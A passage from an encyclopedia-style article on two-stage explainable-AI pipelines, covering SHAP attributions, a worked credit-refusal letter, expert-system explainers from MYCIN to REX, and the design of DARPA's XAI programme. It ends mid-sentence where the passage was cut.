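# Two-stage explanation pipelines: producing an explanation from a model and translating it for the user

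## What a two-stage explanation pipeline is

A two-stage explanation pipeline is a design for software that explains the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a person. The first component extracts a technical account of what the system did, such as a list of the rules it applied or a score for each item of data it used. The second turns that account into something the intended reader can use, such as a paragraph, a chart, a coloured picture or an answer in a conversation. The design belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to give people reasons for AI systems' outputs. It matters most when the people who need the reasons, such as loan applicants or doctors, did not build the system.

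The first stage produces a raw explanation, and the second translates it for the user. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) calls these stages explanation generation and explanation communication, and includes signal lights on a robot among the possible channels for communication. In David Gunning's diagram for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, an explainable model feeds an explanation interface.

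### From the model to the reader

A two-stage explanation pipeline involves four things in sequence: the model, the raw explanation, the presented explanation, and the reader's mental model, or their own picture of how the system works. Each step usually has access to only part of what came before it. For example, an applicant who reads a letter from a bank sees neither the scores behind it nor the model itself.

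An example from automated planning shows the full pipeline. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a parent plan an afternoon with three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so no plan can include both. The user asks how to find time to cook. A large language model (LLM) converts the question into a formal query, and a conventional algorithm finds which goals would have to be dropped and returns a set with one member, the match. A component called the explanation translator then writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match." The paper defines this component as a function from sets of formal explanations to natural language. The LLM does none of the planning. With more goals, the number of conflicts can grow exponentially, and the translator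 then has to choose among them or summarise.

The same raw explanation can be presented in different ways. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), a language model writes solutions to school mathematics problems and tags each piece of reasoning. Templates then render the same tagged content in several interactive formats, including a graph. Because the content stays fixed, the experimenters can attribute differences in participants' performance to the format.

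In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) divide the process more finely, into the evidence taken from a model, the interpretation that gives the evidence a meaning, and the interface that shows the result. In their notation, an extractor $\xi$ takes the input $x$, the prediction $\hat{y}$ and the model $M$ and returns evidence $e = \xi(x, \hat{y}, M)$, and an interpretation $g$ turns $e$ into an explanation. Their example is attention weights, the numbers by which some neural networks weight the words of a sentence. The weights are evidence, and the claim that a larger weight means a more important word is an interpretation, one that later research disproved, according to Rizzo and colleagues. A raw explanation therefore already includes an interpretation when it reaches the translator, and a translator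 that works only from the numbers cannot test that interpretation.

### What a translator does

Software that puts data into words must decide what to say and how to say it. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, list the classical steps: choose the content, group and order it, pick the words, decide how to refer to each thing, divide the material into sentences, and produce grammatical text. For explanations, these steps reduce to selecting, ordering, naming and wording. When the output is a picture, drawing replaces wording.

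Take a rule trace, the record of which if-then rules a program applied. An invented lending program might leave this one:

- Rule 31: IF term > 36 months AND balance < 200 THEN strain = high
- Rule 47: IF strain = high AND guarantor = none THEN decision = refuse

A real trace would probably also contain many housekeeping rules, which the translator discards. The translator can put the decision first, though the program reached it last, and it has to find an ordinary phrase for "strain = high". The result might read: "We refused the loan because you have no guarantor and the repayments look hard for you to meet." The trace does not contain the reason a long loan and a low balance amount to strain, so the translator can give that reason to a reader who asks only if somebody has stored it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues therefore ask what knowledge an explanation facility needs and how to organise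 it, as well as what types of explanation it should give, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter on the medical program MYCIN.

A feature attribution says how much one item of input, such as a house's floor area, raised or lowered a prediction. In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), software selects the features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, and passes only those to a language model. The language model receives entries such as (living area square feet, 2090.00, 16382.07) and a note that the model being explained predicts house prices. It then writes that the living space of 2,090 square feet raises the predicted price by about $16,400, rounding the attribution and adding the dollar sign based on the note.

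When the raw explanation is a heat map, the translator's work is mostly drawing. Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer (a late layer that still keeps track of where things are in the picture) to score each region for its influence on the label. This produces a grid of numbers, which the translator has to stretch to the size of the photograph and colour, choosing a colour scale and the score below which the colour fades out. The grid contains only scores, so a caption writer has to supply a name for the red patch, such as "the dog's ear". Someone also has to choose which label to explain, because Grad-CAM can produce a map for any label, not just the winning one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph, one as evidence for a Siberian husky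 and one as evidence for a transverse flute, and they look nearly the same. The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

### SHAP values

The most used attributions are SHAP values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based them on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case being explained.

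Suppose a credit model predicts the risk of default, and its average prediction is 0.50 when nothing is known about the applicant. Learning the length of the loan moves the prediction to 0.70, and then learning the account balance moves it to 0.85, so the length contributes 0.20 and the balance 0.15. These contributions depend on the order. If the balance comes first, the prediction moves to 0.55 and then to 0.85, so the balance contributes 0.05 and the length 0.30. SHAP averages over the two orders and attributes 0.25 to the length and 0.10 to the balance, which add up to the total change of 0.35.

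For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction given only the values in $S$. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With six features there are 720 orderings and 32 groups to compare for each feature.

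Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only this one has three properties. The scores sum to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that is absent gets zero. And if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its score does not fall. Local accuracy is the useful one for a translator:

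$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

with $\phi_0$ the average prediction, or base value.

In practice, $v(S)$ must be estimated because most models cannot run with inputs missing. Software commonly fills the gaps by averaging over other people's data, often assuming that the features are independent. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) notes that a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees. A SHAP value divides up a prediction the model has already made and does not forecast what would happen if the applicant changed something.

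### A worked credit decision

A hypothetical lender refuses any applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.60 or more. Its model uses six features. The table below shows the raw explanation for one applicant, with the features ordered by size of contribution. The last column marks what the letter to the applicant includes.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution | Running total | In the letter? |
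|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base risk | | | 0.50 | Yes |
| Length of loan | 48 months | +0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Repayment record | 5 years, none missed | −0.22 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Current-account balance | €150 | +0.15 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Time in present job | 9 years | −0.12 | 0.61 | Dropped |
| Amount of loan | €9,000 | +0.08 | 0.69 | Dropped |
| Savings | €2,000 | −0.05 | 0.64 | Dropped |

The translator reports the top three features:

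> We have declined your application because our model estimates a 64% risk that you would not repay, and our limit is 60%. The estimate starts from an average of 50%. The main reason is the loan's 48-month term, which added 30 points. Your five years without a missed payment took off 22 points. The low balance in your current account (€150) added 15 points.

Every number in the letter is correct. Ignoring signs, the six contributions total 0.92 and the three in the letter total 0.67, so the letter keeps 73% of the total magnitude. But an applicant who adds up the letter's figures gets 50 + 30 − 22 + 15 = 73%, not 64%. (The two 73% figures match by coincidence.) The missing 9 points are the net effect of the three dropped features, two of which counted in the applicant's favor. The letter could correct the sum without naming another feature by adding that everything else together took off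 9 points.

The rule for selecting factors matters as much as the number selected. If a letter listed only the three factors against the applicant, adding their 30, 15 and 8 points to the base would give a risk of 103%. The top-three rule leaves out the loan amount, even though its contribution of 8 points is twice the 4 points by which the applicant exceeded the limit. The loan amount is also something an applicant could change, although the SHAP value does not show how far the risk would fall if the applicant asked for less.

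The translation adds words as well as removing them. It describes €150 as "low", a judgement that isn't in the table, and it presents the largest number as a cause by calling it "the main reason".

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe a real pipeline of this kind in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained a model on German loan applications from the 1970s, computed SHAP values for each refused applicant, ranked them by absolute size and put the top three into a prompt for a language model. The prompt also includes the applicant's profile and, for comparison, averages or distributions among accepted applicants. It tells the language model to leave out numerical SHAP values and write no more than 250 words. Without those values, a reader can't add up the contributions and notice a gap like the 9 points above.

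In one applicant's narrative, the predicted risk is 70% against a limit of 25%, and the strongest factor is the 48-month term, followed by a small account balance. The narrative lists the applicant's credit history as a factor that helped. It also includes a remark that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and advice to ask for a loan nearer 18 months. The prompt includes a request for advice, but neither the remark nor the advice comes from the SHAP values.

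The result of checking the finished text depends on what the checker compares it with. Zytek and colleagues score accuracy and completeness separately, so a narrative that gives only some of the values can still count as accurate. The invented letter is accurate against both the six-row table and the three rows the translator received, but it is complete only against the three rows. Zytek and colleagues and Van den Bulck and colleagues both measure completeness against the shortened list, so they don't count anything the selection step removed as missing.

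### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

SHAP values are a post hoc explanation, meaning that software computes them after the fact for a model that people can't follow. An interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, has a structure that a person can follow. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

This difference determines what the translator has to work with. A rule trace from an interpretable model records the computation, while a post hoc explanation summarises or approximates it. Rudin points out that a post hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary.

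Researchers disagree about which models count as interpretable. Rudin gives no general definition and expects it to differ between fields, though for tabular data a small number of terms is often a good sign. Rizzo and colleagues reject a sharp division and prefer a scale, because a model that a practitioner reads easily may be nearly opaque to anyone else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing. They give the example of attention mechanisms, for which later work put this claim in doubt.

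### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. It can be either without being the other. For example, the dataset labels the German applicant's credit history "critical", which sounds unfavourable, but in the model it counted slightly in the applicant's favour, and the narrative presented it that way. Listing it among the reasons for refusal would have read more naturally but been false. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood.

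One of the two comparisons to make in a two-stage pipeline is between the text and the raw explanation, and it is fairly mechanical. Van den Bulck and colleagues check whether the text states the right feature values (value accuracy), direction of influence (sign accuracy) and order of importance (rank accuracy). A text can pass all three checks and still mislead if the raw explanation was wrong about the model.

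Comparing the raw explanation with the model is harder, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests that erase the parts of the input that a heat map marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. They also propose measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition. The tests rest on different assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary between tasks and models.

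Asking readers whether an explanation is faithful does not establish that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

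### Designs without a separate translator

One alternative is to build an interpretable model and show it to the reader. Rudin prints a complete model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for males aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, and a person can apply them in a few seconds. Rudin also gives a points table with five entries, including one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and minus one for release at 40 or over. A total of 2 corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

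Here no component selects or rewords anything for the individual case, and a reader can tell that an item does not count because it is missing from the table. The only translation is layout and labels, so the reader has to do the rest of the interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues make this point about linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They note that the weights describe the model faithfully provided the features are on a common scale, but may mean little to someone without the training.

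The other alternative is a single system, in which a language model receives the loan application and writes both the decision and the reasons for it. In some sense the model still selects, orders and words the content, but it does so internally, as in what van Miltenburg and Lin call end-to-end generation. This leaves no table of contributions to check the text against. In the credit example, anyone with the table can see that the letter omits the applicant's nine years in the job. With a single system, an investigator would have to change the application and see whether the decision and the stated reasons change together.

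*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such self-explanations lean towards plausibility because of how language models learn, and that most evaluations also measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations.

In an intermediate arrangement, a language model explains another model's predictions without receiving any attributions for them. Zytek and colleagues considered this for predictions such as house prices, but chose to translate SHAP values instead because the language model might make things up.

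## Expert systems, 1975–1998: from rule traces to separate explanation programs

The two-stage design developed in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and apply it to a case. The first explanation components mostly just translated those rules into English. Over the next twenty years, researchers gave the explanation component a record of how the rules came about, a model of the user, and, in one design, a body of knowledge that the expert system never used.

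### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. It worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, for example, it looked for rules with conclusions about an organism's identity. Each unknown condition in those rules became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor.

As MYCIN worked, it built what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node records one goal, the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or, if not, why it failed. This tree is the raw explanation. The command WHY moves up the tree from the current question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it.

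In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and displays the rule it is trying, Rule 37. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level in its reasoning and answers that the category will help to identify the organism. The doctor then uses HOW to ask for the basis of the conclusion that the organism is facultative, and MYCIN cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You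 said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN translates its rules into English with templates. Its builders assembled every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function has a template with blanks for its arguments. For example, the code (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) becomes "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule that uses only these functions needs no new explanatory text. The program also does a little selecting and ordering. It separates the conditions it has already established from those still open, and if a rule has several conclusions, it puts the one that bears on the current goal first.

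Doctors could also type questions in English, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns to identify the type of question, then passed the question to a routine for that type. Scott and colleagues call these routines specialists. To explain why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion, a specialist found the rules that would have produced it and reported what had stopped them.

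MYCIN's explainer had access to the rules, the history tree and the doctor's answers, but it did not read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of the program that chooses the next rule to try. The programmers wrote their understanding of the interpreter into the specialists, so anyone who changed the interpreter would have had to check the specialists too.

### Why traces suited engineers better than doctors

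System builders used traces to debug, analyse and maintain the knowledge in an expert system, according to Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, judged that existing explanation facilities served maintenance engineers far better than end users. According to Gilbert, this was because the explanations tended to be verbose and followed the structure of the knowledge base, which was often not an order that users could easily follow.

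The clearest example comes from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis is poisonous in excess, so the program lowered the dose for patients it considered unusually sensitive. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) prints the program's explanation for a patient with myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid. According to the explanation, the program asked about myxedema, added it to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. The three list changes are record-keeping. Setting the factor lowers the dose by a third, but the explanation doesn't state plainly that the dose will go down. A doctor needs only that step, in different words, though a programmer looking for a fault might need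 all four.

The program also could not justify its rules, and leaving out the housekeeping would not have fixed this. It reduced the digitalis dose when a patient's blood calcium was high, but it held no information about why. The reason is that calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmers knew this when they wrote the rule, but the program could apply the rule without that knowledge. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

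Swartout had some evidence that users wanted such reasons. In spring 1979 medical students and fellows ran the advisor and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered in person and recorded on tape. The transcripts suggested three types of question. Some were about the program's method, such as how it calculated a target for the amount of drug in the body. Others asked for a justification. One user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The third type came from confusion over terms. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. The advisor's explanation routines could answer only questions about method. The trial was informal, and Swartout did not count the questions or analyse them formally,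 so it does not show how often users asked each type or whether better answers would have improved their decisions.

Several groups tried to fit explanations to the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that generated different explanations for different types of user. It required information about which items were complex and which were important. Swartout concentrated on the reasons that rule traces left out.

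### XPLAIN: keeping a record of the derivation

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a system that writes the advisor automatically and records how it did so. The automatic programmer draws on two stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis each increase automaticity, and that increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles contain methods, stated without reference to any particular drug. The principle for anticipating toxicity has three parts:

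- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** look for any finding that contributes to a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it as it is.

The automatic programmer searches the domain model for everything that fits the rationale. For digitalis, it finds high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. It writes a dose check for each and saves the match that led to the check. The saved matches are part of a tree called the refinement structure, which runs from the goal "Administer Digitalis" at the top to basic operations such as multiplication at the bottom.

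The explainer assembles its answers from this tree. If a doctor asks why the advisor requests the potassium level, XPLAIN answers that the advisor is anticipating digitalis toxicity. The answer then explains that low potassium and extra digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the advisor reduces the dose when potassium is low. The opening comes from the goal one level up, the causal part from the saved match, and the ending from the program step that requested the potassium level. When the advisor then requests the calcium level, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium, because XPLAIN records what it has already explained.

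Swartout labelled steps according to who would want to read about them. For a doctor, the explainer skips housekeeping steps, which are labelled as computer matters. With that filter off, it reports that the program sets a variable to 1 if a sign of toxicity is present and 0 if it is absent. Swartout expected a maintenance programmer to want this detail.

XPLAIN's explainer had access to the current step, an optional trace of earlier steps, and the whole derivation of the code. It could justify a step as well as describe it, for instance by saying that the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because the patient's calcium level of 13 was above the threshold of 11. Swartout attributes the improvement more to the derivation record than to the explainer's English generation, which was simple.

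Having to supply reasons also exposed a medical error. The old advisor mistakenly treated myxedema as making the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as high calcium does, and the thyroid trace accurately reported that step. When Swartout tried to derive the rule, myxedema failed one of the tests in the domain principles because its effect did not add to those of the other factors in the required way. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body.

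Swartout lists several of XPLAIN's limits. It reproduced major portions of the digitalis advisor but not all of it. It could not explain the tests that had caught the myxedema error, even though some of them are medical, and it did not handle questions about what terms meant. It also could not tell a doctor how much a recommendation mattered. If the advisor scheduled a dose for two in the morning, a doctor would want to know that taking digitalis a few hours earlier or later makes little difference. Wick called the explanations excellent but thought their information best suited to the knowledge engineer, the specialist who builds the expert system. Researchers had made the same complaint about traces.

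### Explainable Expert Systems: planned answers and follow-up questions

DARPA sponsored the successor to XPLAIN, a framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES), at the University of Southern California. It also funded a separate project on explanation at Ohio State University from 1985 to 1989. *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) reports on that project. The final report on EES, *Explainable Expert Systems* (Paris), keeps Swartout's diagnosis that ordinary expert systems have no record of their own design. It adds that their explanations are "one-shot", meaning that the program has no other answer to offer if the user does not understand the first.

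The main demonstration program was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to Lisp code. In a sample session, the user asks for code that is easier to maintain, and the advisor recommends replacing the command setq with setf. The user asks why. The advisor answers that it is trying to make the program more maintainable and that this replacement does so. The user asks why again, which is ambiguous. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve the program. EES interprets the question as being about its last statement, and explains that setf is more general because it can assign a value to any "generalized variable", whereas setq can assign one only to a simple variable. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?". The advisor then gives examples.

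EES can do this because it plans its answers and keeps the plans. An answer begins with a goal concerning the user, such as persuading the user to make the change. A planner looks in a library for strategies that can achieve the goal, chooses one, and breaks it into smaller goals until each corresponds to a single act, such as informing or recommending. The system records its goals, plans and any assumptions it made (Moore and Swartout, 1989, *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*). When the user types "Huh?", EES finds in the record that its last attempt was a definition and tries a different strategy.

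The planner also selects which reason to give. The derivation record for the setq recommendation contains six goals, from "apply the setq-to-setf transformation" up to "enhance the program". The system assumes the user shares two of them, improving the program and making it more maintainable. The planner picks maintainability, the more specific of the two, to avoid explaining reasoning the user already knows. It therefore selects by relevance to a particular reader, whereas the top-three rule for SHAP values selects by size.

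EES gave its explainer more information than any earlier system had: the facts and definitions of the subject, the general problem-solving plans, the derivation record, the execution trace, a model of the user, and its own previous answers. Paris concludes that the explanations are guaranteed to be accurate because the system generates them from the same knowledge that drives its advice. That guarantee means an answer agrees with its sources, even after someone changes the system, but the planner can still leave things out and the user can still misunderstand the answer.

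Paris lists three small demonstration systems built in the framework: the Lisp advisor, a prototype for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, and one to assist cardiologists in intensive care. The report contains sample dialogues but no user study.

### REX: explaining with a second problem solver

Wick and Thompson, by contrast, held that a good explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning and bring in further information, which makes explanation a problem in its own right. Their system, REX (Reconstructive Explainer), runs after the expert system and leaves it unchanged. According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, REX takes the input data and the conclusion and builds a causal chain linking them, using a store of knowledge completely separate from the expert system's.

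In Wick's account, the explainer has access to the beginning and end of the original reasoning, and perhaps some points in between, and uses its own knowledge to reconstruct plausible connections between them. If the expert system's method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can substitute a more understandable route to the same answer. These researchers called the result a line of explanation, as distinct from the line of reasoning that the expert system followed.

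### Must an explanation follow the actual reasoning?

Researchers on both sides knew each other's work well. Paris, Wick, Thompson and Swartout edited the proceedings of a 1988 workshop on explanation and wrote a paper for it, *The Line of Reasoning vs The Line of Explanation*. They disagreed about how far the line of explanation may depart from the line of reasoning.

Swartout bases his position on trust. Expert systems depend on rules of thumb that work in most cases but fail in unusual ones, and a user who suspects a failure should be able to ask what the program did and why. A truthful answer can show that the program is being pushed beyond its expertise. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, make this a formal requirement called fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. For later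 systems, this is called faithfulness. Moore and Paris say the explainer must generate its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve the problem, because nobody can ensure that text a programmer wrote in advance still matches the system after it changes.

Wick and Thompson base their case on what people can use and on how human experts explain. Wick notes that experts forget many of the details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks, and Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Letting the explainer construct its own line of reasoning also lets engineers choose the reasoning method that solves the problem best, without worrying about whether an end user could follow it.

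Swartout's approach requires someone to add knowledge that the expert system doesn't need for its advice, in a form that people can understand. Wick and Thompson's approach can produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful to the system's actual reasoning. For example, if the old digitalis advisor had been given a reconstructive explainer with correct medical knowledge, the explainer might have said that a patient with myxedema got a lower dose because an underactive thyroid slows the removal of the drug. That is medically correct, and a doctor would probably accept it. But the advisor had lowered the dose because it wrongly counted myxedema as a sensitivity, and the explanation would have hidden this mistake. The original trace is cluttered with housekeeping steps, but it shows the check for "sensitivity due to thyroid-function", which a cardiologist could have challenged.

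Wick argues that reconstruction can also reveal faults. An explainer that tries to justify a rule the system learned from experience may find exceptions that the learning process missed. In the digitalis case, this would work only if the explainer had to account for the thyroid rule itself. An explainer that can use any sound argument for the lower dose need not report that the advisor's own reasoning was unsound. The user's protection against such faults therefore depends on how much of the original reasoning the explainer must respect.

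The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. XPLAIN's justifications also include facts that the program doesn't use when it runs, such as the fact that calcium increases automaticity. Swartout can defend including this fact because it helped to produce the code, whereas REX's additions may have played no part in either the decision or the program's design. Swartout also proposed that future systems should tell "white lies". An early version of the digitalis advisor reduced the dose by a fixed amount when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version reduced it on a sliding scale. Swartout suggested explaining the simpler, outdated version first, then correcting it from a stored record of the differences. He therefore accepted an explanation that temporarily departed from the computation, provided the system held the true account and could lead the user to it. REX had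 no such requirement, at least as Wick describes the approach.

Opinion moved towards Wick and Thompson's view. Wick recalls heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation is a primary task, on a level with solving the problem. By 1993 most participants agreed that it is. They also concluded that reconstruction could, for some users, answer comparative questions such as "why not?" without access to the expert system's method, though they noted that it raised difficult issues. Wick was an advocate of the approach, and the summary of the 1993 workshop describes arguments and a shift in opinion but contains no measurements of what users understood or decided.

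### A separate layer of knowledge for communication

In 1998, Barzilay and colleagues objected to both designs on practical grounds. Developers had been slow to adopt frameworks such as EES because the extra knowledge seemed to add work without helping the system do its main job. REX avoided that work but had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning, such as finding causal chains. Both designs also required one person to have two kinds of expertise, but an expert on infections or computer security is seldom also an expert on communication.

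Their alternative divides the work among three people. A knowledge engineer builds the expert system in the usual way. The subject expert writes sample explanations, and a communication engineer studies them to find out which concepts and relationships people need, then uses these to build a second, simpler model of the subject. The knowledge engineer adds rules that make the expert system fill in this second model with the details of the case as it reasons, so no separate program has to work out the reasons afterwards. A text planner then turns the completed model into prose.

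They tested the method by building an explainer for the Security Assistant, a program that recommends protection for computer systems. When the program finds no direct defence against some kind of damage, it tries to block whatever makes the damage possible. In the paper's example, it recommends security measures at a site called Ramstein to protect a data file. The explanation gives the chain of events that the measures would interrupt: an illegal login may allow illegal access, which may allow someone to modify the file directly, which may result in its data being substituted. The planner can also use the same completed model to produce a short on-screen version with links to more detail.

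The second model is deliberately less detailed than the first. In the expert system, the relation "prevents" connects a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the location of that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. In the model for communication, it connects only the defence and the damage it prevents. Barzilay and colleagues argue that the five-part version suits a machine's reasoning and the two-part version is closer to how people think. But the two-part version leaves out what could make the defence fail. The second model also entirely omits another relation, which records the likely methods of attack on an asset at a given location.

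This explainer has access only to what the added rules write into the second model. Its account comes from the actual run of the expert system, so it is closer to Swartout's requirement than REX is, but someone has decided in advance which parts of the run to pass on and in what form. If the added rules misrepresent the reasoning, the text planner cannot detect it. Barzilay and colleagues report no test with users, and they acknowledge that the second model does not imitate the steps of the reasoning. The explainer can therefore give the reasons for a recommendation, but it is not well suited to explaining why the system asks a question, which is what MYCIN's users first wanted to know.

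## The DARPA programme, 2015–2021: its design, reasons and outcome

Every design from MYCIN to the Security Assistant started from rules that a person had written and could read. By the mid-2010s the most capable AI systems were neural networks and other models that learned from data, and they had no such rules to translate. DARPA, which had sponsored Explainable Expert Systems, took up the problem again. It formulated a new programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software.

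DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The call attributes the lack of explanations partly to AI's success. The old logical systems left a trace of their steps, but they cost too much to build and handled real-world complexity badly. Models that learn their own internal representations work better but are harder to explain. DARPA therefore focused mainly on new machine learning methods.

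### The user's questions and the three research problems

DARPA designed the programme for people who depend on an AI system's output and need to know the reasons for it. Its examples include an intelligence analyst who has to understand why an algorithm picked out certain activity for investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous vehicle on later missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that the user is an expert in the field of application but not in AI.

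The day after the announcement, the programme's manager briefed potential bidders. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed six things such a user wants to know: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. A table of SHAP values for one loan application helps mainly with the first. The questions about success, failure and trust concern the model's behaviour over many cases, and the table covers only one. To correct an error, the user also needs some way to change the model. DARPA expected that most machine learning methods of the time would not allow this.

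The programme set three research problems. Developers had to produce explainable models, meaning learned models that can supply material for explanations, and design explanation interfaces, which present the explanations and let the user question them. Psychologists were to work out what makes an explanation effective. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the interface techniques as "capable of translating models" into explanation dialogues, so DARPA also thought of the second stage as translation.

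In 2017 Gunning illustrated the idea with a photograph of a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs the label "cat" and a probability of 0.93. The system DARPA wanted would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of another feature it had used. This requires something in the model that corresponds to whiskers, and an interface that selects whiskers for the explanation and either names or shows them.

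DARPA asked interface designers to take account of the user's task and mental model, and to consider examples and analogies as well as charts and text. It wanted users to be able to question an explanation and ask for more detail, as they could with EES. The system also had to convey how uncertain it was.

### Three strategies for explainable models

DARPA assumed that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, often gives the best predictions and is the hardest to explain. A decision tree is easy to explain but usually less accurate. A graph in Gunning's briefing puts neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The label on the explainability axis includes the word "notional", so the positions illustrate the assumption and are not measurements. The 2016 announcement states the tension between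 accuracy and explainability as a fact, but three years later Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* only that there seems to be one. Rudin and others dispute the assumption.

Because of this assumption, DARPA wanted to give future developers a range of methods that struck the balance at different points, rather than one best method. It suggested three strategies for producing these methods.

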